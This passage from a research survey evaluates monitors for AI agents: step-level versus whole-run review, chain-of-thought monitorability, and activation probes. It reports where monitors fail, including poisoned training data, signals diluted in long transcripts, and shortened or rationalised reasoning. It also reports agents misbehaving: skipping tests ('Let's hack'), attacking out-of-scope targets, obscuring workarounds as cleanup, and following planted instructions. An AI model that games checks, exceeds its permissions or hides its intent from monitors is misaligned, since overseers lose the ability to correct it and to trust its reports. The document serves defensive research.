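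PRODIGAL got its best results by comparing individuals with their own past, but this method may transfer less well to AI agents. An agent may start each task without memory of the last one, and its owner may replace the underlying model every few months. The nearest substitute is probably a record of earlier runs of the same kind of task. A monitor could compare one backup repair with hundreds of others, much as Haidar and colleagues compared employees with people in the same role.

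Comparing an agent with its peers has a deeper problem, because the peers may be copies of the same model. To reduce false alarms, Facade ignores an unusual access if several employees with similar colleagues make similar accesses at about the same time. They probably share a legitimate reason, and several employees are less likely than one to be working for an attacker. This is a reasonable assumption about people who joined the company separately, but copies of one model may share a wrong goal, so similar behavior among them would provide little reassurance. Facade's designers say that the system in its present form does not apply to AI agents, because agents have no meetings, managers or code-review partners from which it could learn their roles.

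A shared goal would also affect what a detector learns to treat as normal. Facade depends on nearly all past behaviour being innocent. When the researchers added a few copies of the simulated attacks to Facade's training data, labelled as innocent, it could still find them. With 256 copies of each, it did worse than chance. A company that trained a monitor on a misaligned model's past behaviour could have the same problem from the start, because the monitor would learn to treat misaligned behaviour as normal.

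## Judging each step or the whole run: experiments with AI agents

A company that records everything its agents do still has to decide how much of the record a monitor reads before each verdict, and whether the monitor gives that verdict before or after the agent acts. These choices are separate, because a monitor can stop an action whether it has read only that action or everything that led up to it. A monitor that waits until the run ends has the most evidence, but it can no longer stop any of the actions in that run.

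Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an action-level monitor, which Anthropic describes in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This classifier reviews each tool call (a request to run a command or use a program) before it takes effect, and blocks calls that appear to delete files in bulk, leak sensitive data or run malicious code. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people eventually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours.

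The website gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the classifier. Its first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 1.8% of 1,000 artificial examples of data theft. The full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of the real calls but missed 5.7% of the thefts. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager agent behavior. Even at 0.4%, about a third of innocent sessions with 100 calls would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

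OpenAI reviews whole runs of the coding agents that its staff use, including the agents' written reasoning. The review happens within 30 minutes after an interaction ends, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by OpenAI's own tests. That is fewer than one run in 10,000, few enough for people to investigate. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a review half an hour later could have explained the loss but not prevented it.

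### Between one step and the whole run

Several designs give a monitor only part of the history. A *sliding window* shows it the last few actions, such as the latest three, so the monitor would not see that the backup agent opened the credentials file 40 steps earlier. A *running summary* replaces older steps with short notes that a model keeps updating. The notes can preserve an early step indefinitely, but only if the model identifies it at the time as something that may matter later. A *running state* records only a small, fixed set of facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and the most powerful tool it has used, and keeps them for the whole run.

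These designs exist partly because rereading is expensive. A monitor that reads the full history before each action of a 100-step run reads one step, then two, then three, and so on:

$$1+2+\dots+100=\frac{100\times 101}{2}=5{,}050$$

Software can store and reuse some of this work, so the real cost grows more slowly.

| What the monitor reads | Steps read in a 100-step run | Can it stop an action? | Typical error |
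|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 100 | Yes | Misses harm that depends on earlier steps |
| The latest three actions | 297 | Yes | Forgets anything older |
| The action and a running summary or state | 100, plus updates | Yes | Loses whatever the summary or state leaves out |
| The full history, before every action | 5,050 | Yes | Overlooks a brief signal, or reacts to old events |
| The finished run, once | 100 | No | Gives the right verdict too late |

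Even an action-level monitor usually needs some context. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the monitor receives the user's instruction, the computer's current state and the proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The state matters because the same command can delete a test volume or a live one.

### SafetyDrift

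In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared a running-state monitor they built with monitors that judge single steps. In their example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves some notes and emails the summary, but the email also contains raw customer data. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak the data.

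Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has only read sensitive data is rated mild. If it then sends something over the network that it can't take back, its rating changes to violated.

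Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to each other level in one step. If $P$ is the table of these probabilities, the chance that an agent now at level $i$ commits a violation within $h$ steps is

$$[P^h]_{i,\text{violated}}$$

This works because an agent that reaches the violated level stays there. The monitor has a separate table for each type of task and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation passes a threshold.

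The runs came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet working on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The tasks were split evenly among data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. The model attempted each task between five and ten times, producing 357 runs that averaged 8.3 steps. The researchers kept 72 runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
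|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% | 0.8 |
| Language model judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% | 1.4 |
| Language model judging with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 1.2 |
| Running state | 94.7% | 11.8% | 8.0 |

The running-state monitor also raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving the language model three steps of context let it catch two more violations but caused three more false alarms, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that trajectory-level modelling is necessary because judging single steps misses how risk builds up.

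However, the type of task alone would have given nearly the same result. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with four of 90 administration runs and two of 67 debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at its first step, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 runs with violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These rates are about the same as the monitor's.

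The monitor's probabilities suggest that it worked in much this way. The chance of a violation within five steps was 56% to 67% at every level of risk in data-handling tasks, and below 5% at every level in administration and debugging. With a single threshold of 50%, the monitor would flag every data-handling run and no administration or debugging run. The language models it was compared with did not have these statistics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of remembering earlier steps.

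The labels also favoured the running-state monitor. The researchers applied the same 12 rules to decide which runs contained violations. Fixed rules classified 85% of the steps, and a language model classified the rest. These labels depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that removed every customer's name before emailing its summary could still receive a violation label, and a language model that correctly found no violation would be scored as wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

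Even with perfect labels, the experiment would measure harm, not goals. Claude Sonnet was doing its assigned work, and nothing suggests that it wanted to leak anything. Under the 12 rules, the backup agent reaches the elevated level when it opens the credentials file and the critical level when it then runs a command, whether it is repairing the backup or stealing the database. A running state helps prevent harm by showing what the agent could do next, but it may not reveal which goal the agent is pursuing.

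### What the history adds

A better test of context would give the same monitor the same question and vary only how much it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this comparison as part of a study of 17 monitors and about 6,200 transcripts. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse, and in both the harmful purpose belongs to someone other than the agent. In one, a user splits a harmful task into several requests that look innocent separately. In the other, the agent encounters a harmful instruction in something it reads, such as an email.

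The benchmark also tests whether a monitor can find where the harm begins. Pramod and colleagues mark a *harm window* in each harmful transcript, which runs from the agent's first commitment to doing something harmful to the action that completes the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. The median window is ten messages long when the user spreads out the task, but only two when the agent reads a planted instruction.

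The table shows results for monitors built on Gemma 4, a Google model, with thresholds that keep false positives to at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Spread-out tasks: flagged | First flag in window | Planted instructions: flagged | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Full history; the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
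| Quotes that a model picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Full history; the purpose of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | – |

The monitors in the top two rows both judge the agent's current action, but only one is given the history. Adding the history reduced the share of harmful transcripts missed from 21.6% to 5.7% for spread-out tasks and from 18.5% to 0.3% for planted instructions. This is much stronger evidence that context helps than the SafetyDrift results. But the monitor given only the current message still caught about four in five harmful transcripts, so even tasks designed to look innocent in pieces often contain at least one revealing message.

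The bottom row shows that a transcript's history can also mislead a monitor. In the planted-instruction cases, the innocent transcripts also contain the instruction, but the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found the same problem in a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The monitor gave early warnings in all 99 runs where the agent had encountered an attack but stayed safe.

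Pramod and colleagues then tested monitors on transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts, far above the 10% limit. If the monitor's job is to stop the agent from doing harm, these flags are false alarms. They might still be useful to someone who wants to know what the user was trying to do.

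The same distinction matters for interpreting the poor timing. On spread-out tasks, even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. A flag on a preparatory step is too early to report harm, but it may correctly identify the agent's purpose. But early flags can also be wrong. For one of the 21 that the researchers inspected, the transcript contained nothing harmful up to that point.

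The benchmark has its own weaknesses. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. Pramod and colleagues also picked the thresholds using the same transcripts they used to measure the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of spread-out tasks with a well-timed flag fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

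A model may not use the history it has available. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models as agents on harmful tasks spread over several requests. For example, one request might ask the agent to list the contents of a directory, and a later one to delete them. The unprotected agents completed between 41% and 63% of 295 tasks, although they had access to the whole conversation. The researchers obtained safe responses from the same models by putting the whole objective into a single request, and used these responses as training examples. So the models could recognise the harm when the whole objective was presented at once.

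Dai and colleagues compared two ways of combining information from different steps. In the first, a separate model kept a running record of safety-related facts, which reduced the share of attacks completed to between 16% and 34%. Their own method compresses the whole conversation into eight lists of numbers and feeds them to the agent before each action, which reduced the share to between 0% and 7%. The record caused refusals in five of 50 innocent tasks, while the compression caused none. The record also needed more than 8 gigabytes of extra computer memory, and the compression needed about 3 megabytes or less.

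The ranking was different on another benchmark, which uses planted instructions. The running memory let through about 1% of attacks or less, while the compression let through between 4% and 13%, although agents with the compression completed more of their innocent work. The study is evidence that agents with the same history can behave very differently depending on how they process it. It doesn't measure how much seeing the history helps, because all the agents could see it and the researchers trained the defences differently.

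### Predicting misconduct from an unfinished run

A monitor that recognised a wrong goal during the preparation could act before any harm occurred. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this ability and, of these experiments, comes closest to examining goals. It contains 1,000 trajectories of five to ten steps, in pairs that carry out the same task. One trajectory in each pair has a hidden unethical objective. For example, someone running university admissions publishes the criteria, revises the scoring and discusses which applicants fit which professors. These steps are normal, but they can also prepare for admitting favoured candidates. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the run will end in misconduct.

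Pairing the trajectories means that a monitor can't succeed by recognising the type of task, as it could in SafetyDrift. *PreAct-Bench* reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate $D$ with the share of flags that are correct, $C$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2DC}{D+C}$$

Half of the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that flagged everything would have $D=1$ and $C=0.5$, for a score of 0.667. The table gives averages over five areas, including law, politics and cybersecurity.

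| Who or what judges | All steps before the misconduct | First 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.796 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.79 |
| A rule that flags everything | 0.667 | 0.667 |

People did best, although the researchers left out participants who scored below 0.3. Gemma and Qwen flagged very few of the unethical trajectories when given only 40% of the steps, usually two or three. We would expect this from instrumental ambiguity, since early steps tend to serve both objectives. GPT-4o is a puzzling exception, because it scored higher when given fewer steps.

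*PreAct-Bench* also calculates what would happen if only 8% of trajectories were unethical. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but miss 31% of the unethical trajectories. Gemma would miss only 14%, but about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.4's lack of false alarms is more promising, but the test is too small to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of a few in 1,000, which would be too high if misconduct were much rarer than 8%.

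How a monitor reads the steps matters as well as how many it reads, because a monitor that judges each step separately is still doing action-level monitoring, even if it reads the whole trajectory. Qwen3 30B's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588 when the researchers used the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In many of its mistakes, that version judged each step acceptable on its own and never considered what the steps might achieve together. *PreAct-Bench* calls this error "local myopia".

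These trajectories are short descriptions written by GPT-5-mini, not records of real agents' actions. The unethical ones originally contained telltale phrases such as "frame as", which the researchers replaced with neutral wording. Any remaining differences in style would help a monitor identify the unethical trajectories without providing evidence about the agent's goals. The people who judged the trajectories also agreed only moderately, so some trajectories may not have a clear right answer.

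### Diluted signals and late verdicts

Language models can overlook a few revealing lines in a very long record. More history should never hurt an ideal observer, because steps unrelated to the agent's goal have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the evidence.

*Classifier Context Rot* measured this effect using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the leading models of spring 2026, as monitors. The researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless work, about the length of several novels, to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent did something dangerous. The models missed the dangerous action two to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. With harmless work both before and after the action, one model's detection rate fell to 5% when it answered without extended reasoning. The models did better when they checked the transcript at several points, because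 some checks came soon after the action.

Length affects some monitors more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of two to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short records but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short records did not predict this drop. In the study by Dai and colleagues, adding up to eight innocent requests made little difference, but eight requests are far shorter than 800,000 tokens. Anyone who plans to monitor long runs therefore needs to test the monitor on runs of that length.

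Judgments of a finished run can also be wrong. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmark results in which even leading models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when judging whether completed runs were safe.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly monitors react. They had language models write trajectories for coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incidents. Each "rogue" trajectory departs from its authorised task at a known step, in a way that causes or risks harm. It is paired with a trajectory that completes the same task faithfully. The monitors see each proposed action before it runs, along with the earlier steps.

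| Monitor | Rogue runs caught | Innocent runs flagged | Catches that came within three steps of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging each step in context | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |

The text patterns seem to catch most rogue runs, but their first alarm came an average of five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. Choosing a step at random would have placed 24% of the alarms within three steps of the point where the agent departed from its task, so the patterns gave no information about when that happened. GPT-4.1-mini usually flagged the exact step where the agent departed. Its timing was least accurate for improper access rights and stolen data, the kinds of harm the backup agent's steps could lead to. About 7% of its alarms on rogue runs came too early, on steps that looked suspicious but were innocent.

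This result shows that a company can have both early verdicts and context, because a monitor can judge each proposed action in light of what came before. Doing so takes more computation than judging the action alone. The researchers tested this on 108 rogue runs and 108 innocent ones. The average trajectory in their collection had only about 13 steps, too few for dilution to matter. GPT-4.1-mini was about 17 times as likely to flag a rogue run as an innocent one, so most flags would still be wrong if rogue runs were rare.

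### When to judge a single step

Checking each action makes most sense when the action would be hard to undo and the danger is visible in the action itself, as when an agent tries to delete a live database. The monitor has to check what the command would delete and whether a backup exists, but not the agent's reason for running it.

Such a check can be worthwhile even if nearly all its interruptions are unnecessary. Suppose one in 1,000 commands to delete live storage is wrong, each wrong deletion costs the company $100,000, and asking an engineer costs $10. Without the check, the expected loss is $100 per command, so asking every time saves an average of $90 per command, even though the engineer will approve 999 of every 1,000 requests. The same check on reading a file would waste money, because a wrong read rarely does damage by itself. Asking too often would also bring back the approval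 fatigue that led Anthropic to build its classifier.

In *StepSafe* (2026), training a step-level monitor means teaching it when an interruption prevents harm and when it only disrupts safe work. A model that judges finished runs well will not necessarily do this well. *StepGuard* (2026) compared a small safety model, trained to judge agents, with the general model it was built from. The safety model was better at judging whole runs but worse at judging single steps.

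Checking an action on its own is not enough when the danger depends on what the agent did earlier. Sending an email is harmless in most runs, but it may leak data if the agent has just read customer records. A company could have its monitor track the agent's earlier actions and use them to decide which later ones to examine. For example, the monitor could let emails through until the agent opens the customer database, then check the contents of each message before it leaves the company.

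## Inferring an AI agent's intent from its behaviour, reasoning and internal states

A monitor can stop an agent from emailing customer records without knowing whether the agent intended to leak them. To detect a wrong goal, the monitor has to estimate what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers have tried to estimate this from agents' behaviour, their chains of thought and language models' internal activations. But they can check an estimate only against something they can observe, which so far has usually been a failed task, a planted hint or a harmful act rather than the agent's goal.

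### Guessing the task from the behaviour

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for white blackout shades that measure 66 by 66 inches, are easy to install and cost under $90. The agent finds a shade that the seller can cut to size and is about to click "Buy Now". When researchers asked a language model whether the agent had done the job correctly, the model answered yes, because the shade was within budget and the seller could cut it to 66 inches.

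*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) presents InferAct, a less direct method for catching this mistake. It runs only when the agent attempts an action that people have marked as critical, such as a purchase.

1. A language model reads the agent's actions and their results, but not the user's request, and writes down the task that the agent seems to be doing.
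2. The model compares this inferred task with the request. If completing the inferred task would also fulfil the request, the action goes ahead.
3. If it would not, the agent may simply be partway through the job, so the model considers whether the agent is making progress towards the request. If it isn't, InferAct alerts the user.

In the example, the model inferred that the agent was looking for a white blackout shade under $30 that could be cut to size. Such a shade would not necessarily be 66 by 66 inches, so InferAct raised an alert.

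Fang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and chores in a simulated home. InferAct had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and language model. The score hides large differences because it averages two F1 scores, one for finding failed runs and one for recognising successful ones. An earlier version of the paper, Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), gives enough detail to work out how many runs each method flagged. The table shows these counts for detectors built on Meta's Llama 3 70B. The likelihood ratio here compares failed runs with successful ones.

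| Task | Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Asking directly | 8 of 182 | 3 of 90 | 1.3 |
| Shopping | InferAct | 149 of 182 | 53 of 90 | 1.4 |
| Questions | Asking directly | 9 of 68 | 2 of 172 | 11 |
| Questions | InferAct | 24 of 68 | 30 of 172 | 2.0 |
| Chores | Asking directly | 6 of 18 | 18 of 87 | 1.6 |
| Chores | InferAct | 14 of 18 | 7 of 87 | 9.7 |

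InferAct caught most of the bad purchases, while the direct method missed nearly all of them. But InferAct also flagged more than half of the good purchases. Its flags were much more reliable on household chores. On the search questions, the direct method caught fewer failures than InferAct but its flags were more reliable, though there were only 11 of them. In one comparison, InferAct still halved the checking a user had to do, and performance fell by only about 3%.

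All of these failures were errors by an agent trying to do what the user asked. A hidden goal would be harder to detect. Suppose the backup agent repairs the nightly job and also lets an outside account read the copy, so that it can pass the records to a buyer. A model that reads the agent's actions might correctly infer the task "repair the backup and give another account access". Completing that task would still fulfil the engineer's request, so InferAct would let the action through.

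Fang and colleagues had good reason to use this one-way comparison. An agent that buys a grey vanity bench with metal legs has fulfilled a request for a vanity bench, even though the user never mentioned the colour or the legs. A comparison that also flagged anything beyond the request would flag the grey bench as well as the extra account. And if the agent had only copied the database so far, the model would probably infer a repair whatever the agent's goal, because the steps fit that task.

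### What the chain of thought adds

An agent's written reasoning can settle some cases that its actions leave open. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that learned to fix code until its tests passed. The model sometimes skipped the tests instead, and it often stated this plan openly in its chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A GPT-4o monitor caught far more of this cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. This advantage is likely to grow with the amount of work an agent does, because a reviewer could easily notice a sentence about planting a bug but might never find the bug itself in 10,000 lines of new code.

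Guan and colleagues examined this more systematically in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict particular facts about an agent's behaviour, and they measure it with 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change one thing about the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
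- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can predict something that researchers can measure in the result, such as whether the agent's code cheats on its tests.

The intervention evaluations come closest to testing for a reason behind an action, because the researchers supplied the reason themselves.

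The main score builds on the g-mean, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a study of 12 models, defines as the geometric mean of a monitor's sensitivity and specificity. If $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, the square of the g-mean is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = D\,(1-F)$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. However, the score is a poor guide when misconduct is rare. A monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% scores 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 of a monitor with rates of 90% and 1%. But a flag from the second monitor is much stronger evidence of misconduct, with a likelihood ratio of 90 compared with 19 for the first.

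Intervention evaluations need a different calculation. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a simple version. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that end in the hinted answer when the agent receives a hint, and $p_0$ the share that do so without one. If $f$ is the share of the hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint, then

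$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{f}{R},\,1\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose agents give the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 30% of runs without it. The hint must have changed the answer in at least 50% of runs with the hint, which is at least 62.5% of the runs with the hint that ended in the hinted answer. A monitor that attributes half of these hinted answers to the hint scores 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

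*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out a limit of such scores. Researchers generally can't identify the runs in which the hint changed the answer, because that depends on what the agent would have answered without it. They can check whether a monitor flagged enough runs, and OpenAI's version also penalises false alarms, but they can't check whether the monitor flagged exactly the right ones. Likewise, they can't read an agent's intention from a log, because intention also depends on what the agent would have done under different conditions.

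In almost every setting that Guan and colleagues studied, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, though this would sacrifice a little capability and use more computation. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought. One test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, was a clear exception, because the models' reasoning revealed very little about it.

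Guan and colleagues also tried asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The agent could still see its original reasoning and answer, and it wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors that read this new reasoning did better, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly helped further. Monitors that saw only the agent's reply improved less. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their replies but reveal more in their reasoning. Models do sometimes reply frankly, as o3 did to METR. Follow-up questions use no resources until they are asked, so a company could save them for runs that already look suspicious. These results are preliminary because the researchers tried only a few kinds of question.

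These monitors work best on models that have not been trained to satisfy them, because such training can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

### When reasoning tells more than actions

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a chain of thought could help even a perfect monitor. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the agent's output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Then

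$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

Here $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows the prompt can learn about $Y$ from the reasoning. If it is 0.02 nats, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Reasoning can reveal a great deal about the output without revealing the property that matters:

$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid Y,X)$$

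The first term on the right is all the information the reasoning gives about the output. The second is the information it gives beyond whether the code cheats, such as which functions the agent will write and what it will call them. Subtracting the second leaves the information about cheating. An agent might plan its code in detail without including anything in the plan that distinguishes an honest solution from a cheating one. The left side would then be zero, however closely the code followed the plan. So a link between reasoning and output is necessary for this kind of monitoring but not sufficient.

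The theory compares reasoning with the prompt alone, not with actions, but it also helps explain when reasoning should be more useful to a monitor than actions. Anwar and colleagues assume that the property $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, so a monitor that understood the output perfectly would gain nothing from the reasoning. If real monitors do better with the reasoning, they must be missing information in the output, which is plausible for a long program.

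A goal doesn't fit this assumption, since two agents with different goals can produce the same output. For a goal $G$, the quantity that matters is

$$I(G;Z\mid X,O)$$

which is what the reasoning tells someone who already knows the prompt and has understood every action. It can be large. The honest backup agent might write that it needs to test the new storage, while the thief might write that it has found a buyer. But if both write "I need a copy to test the new storage", it is zero, and the observer learns no more from the reasoning than from the copy.

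Anwar and colleagues divide the errors of real monitors into two kinds. An information gap occurs when the monitor fails to predict from the reasoning what the agent will do, and an elicitation error occurs when it predicts this correctly but misjudges whether the action counts as cheating. They expect elicitation error to cause most failures with today's models. Using a copy of the agent's model as the monitor would remove the information gap, but if the model had a wrong goal, the monitor might have it too.

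### Shorter reasoning in newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and tested it using Guan and colleagues' evaluations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that read everything both did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but still did much worse overall than monitors with access to the reasoning.

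Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. AISI found that, without any written reasoning, it could solve mathematical problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes at 50% reliability, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

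When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap closed, but not all. In one evaluation, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but its reasoning justified each answer on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Someone reading one of these chains of thought would have found a sensible argument and no sign of the patient's influence. In another evaluation, Astra tended to describe a workaround that broke the task's rules as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a model, like a person, may give an honest-sounding reason that is only part of the real one.

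Reasoning can also show what an agent knew. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. In a sample of the runs most likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of the challenge in its chain of thought, so it had not overlooked them. But it also often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it believed they were fake, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

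The decline in monitorability does not affect every new kind of model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a diffusion text model was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, although its chains of thought were shorter. Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass their calculations through the same layers several times before producing each word. On logic puzzles that came with a hint and an instruction not to mention it, doubling the number of loops in one small model cut the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8%. The effects were weaker on other tasks, and looped models were not harder to monitor in general.

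DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test the researchers used, so the monitor had no misbehaviour to detect. This will happen more often as models improve. Researchers can still measure whether a model's reasoning reveals harmless facts, such as which theorem it used, but nobody knows how well that predicts whether the reasoning would reveal a wrong goal.

### Probing internal states

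If a model does not write something down, its internal activity may still contain a trace of it. A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for such a trace. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers $x$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot x + c)}}$$

Researchers choose the weights $u$ and the constant $c$ using examples that they have already labelled.

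Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, use probes to judge the runs of AI agents. Developers often use guard models for this, trained to label text as safe or unsafe. These models are good at spotting openly harmful content, but an agent can do harm without producing any. For example, an agent asked to check an invoice might pay it. The vendor and amount might be correct and no message might look harmful, but the user authorised only a review.

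Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of agent runs with identical messages and an identical final action. One run in each pair lacked some of the information about the tool that the agent used, which made the action unsafe. Three guard models gave the unsafe run a higher risk score no more often than chance. But a simple measurement of the activity inside these models ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% inside general-purpose models. When the researchers removed the same information from a tool that the agent never used, the measurement fell to near chance, as it should have.

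Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor called TACIT from such measurements. On six benchmarks, the best guard model averaged a macro-F1 score of 62.3. A single linear probe scored 80.7, and a version that combines several layers scored 86.2. TACIT's lead was much smaller when they tested it on each benchmark after leaving that benchmark out of training. It then averaged 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the guard model. Much of TACIT's advantage therefore depends on training on similar examples.

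TACIT probes the internal states of a separate model that has read the record of the agent's run, not those of the agent itself. Its labels indicate whether the run was unsafe, not what the agent intended. The probe shows that the model's internal states can contain signs of danger that its output leaves out. Two agents with the same record would receive the same score, even if one made an honest mistake and the other meant to do harm.

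Probes on the model that is about to act could in principle do better, but Fomin, David and LeVi report three failures in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

In the first test, a direction in internal activity perfectly separated a specially trained version of a Qwen model from the original. A monitor based on that direction then raised no alarm in any of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action.

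The second test used probes on a Llama model. Probes for a prompt's subject area ranked a random example from the right area above one from another area 99.9% of the time. The best probe for the model's future behaviour scored 80.1% on the same measure, and its predictions were only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common behaviour. Probes trained on one subject area and applied to another gave no benefit in five of six cases.

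In the third test, the researchers measured internal signals associated with emotions in a Gemma model that had the opportunity to commit blackmail. The signals had recognisable meanings, but when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. A probe applied before that point can't predict a choice that depends on what comes after it. Changing the signals also affected behaviour less specifically than the researchers had hoped, since changing unrelated signals, such as those for cats and the weather, had effects too.

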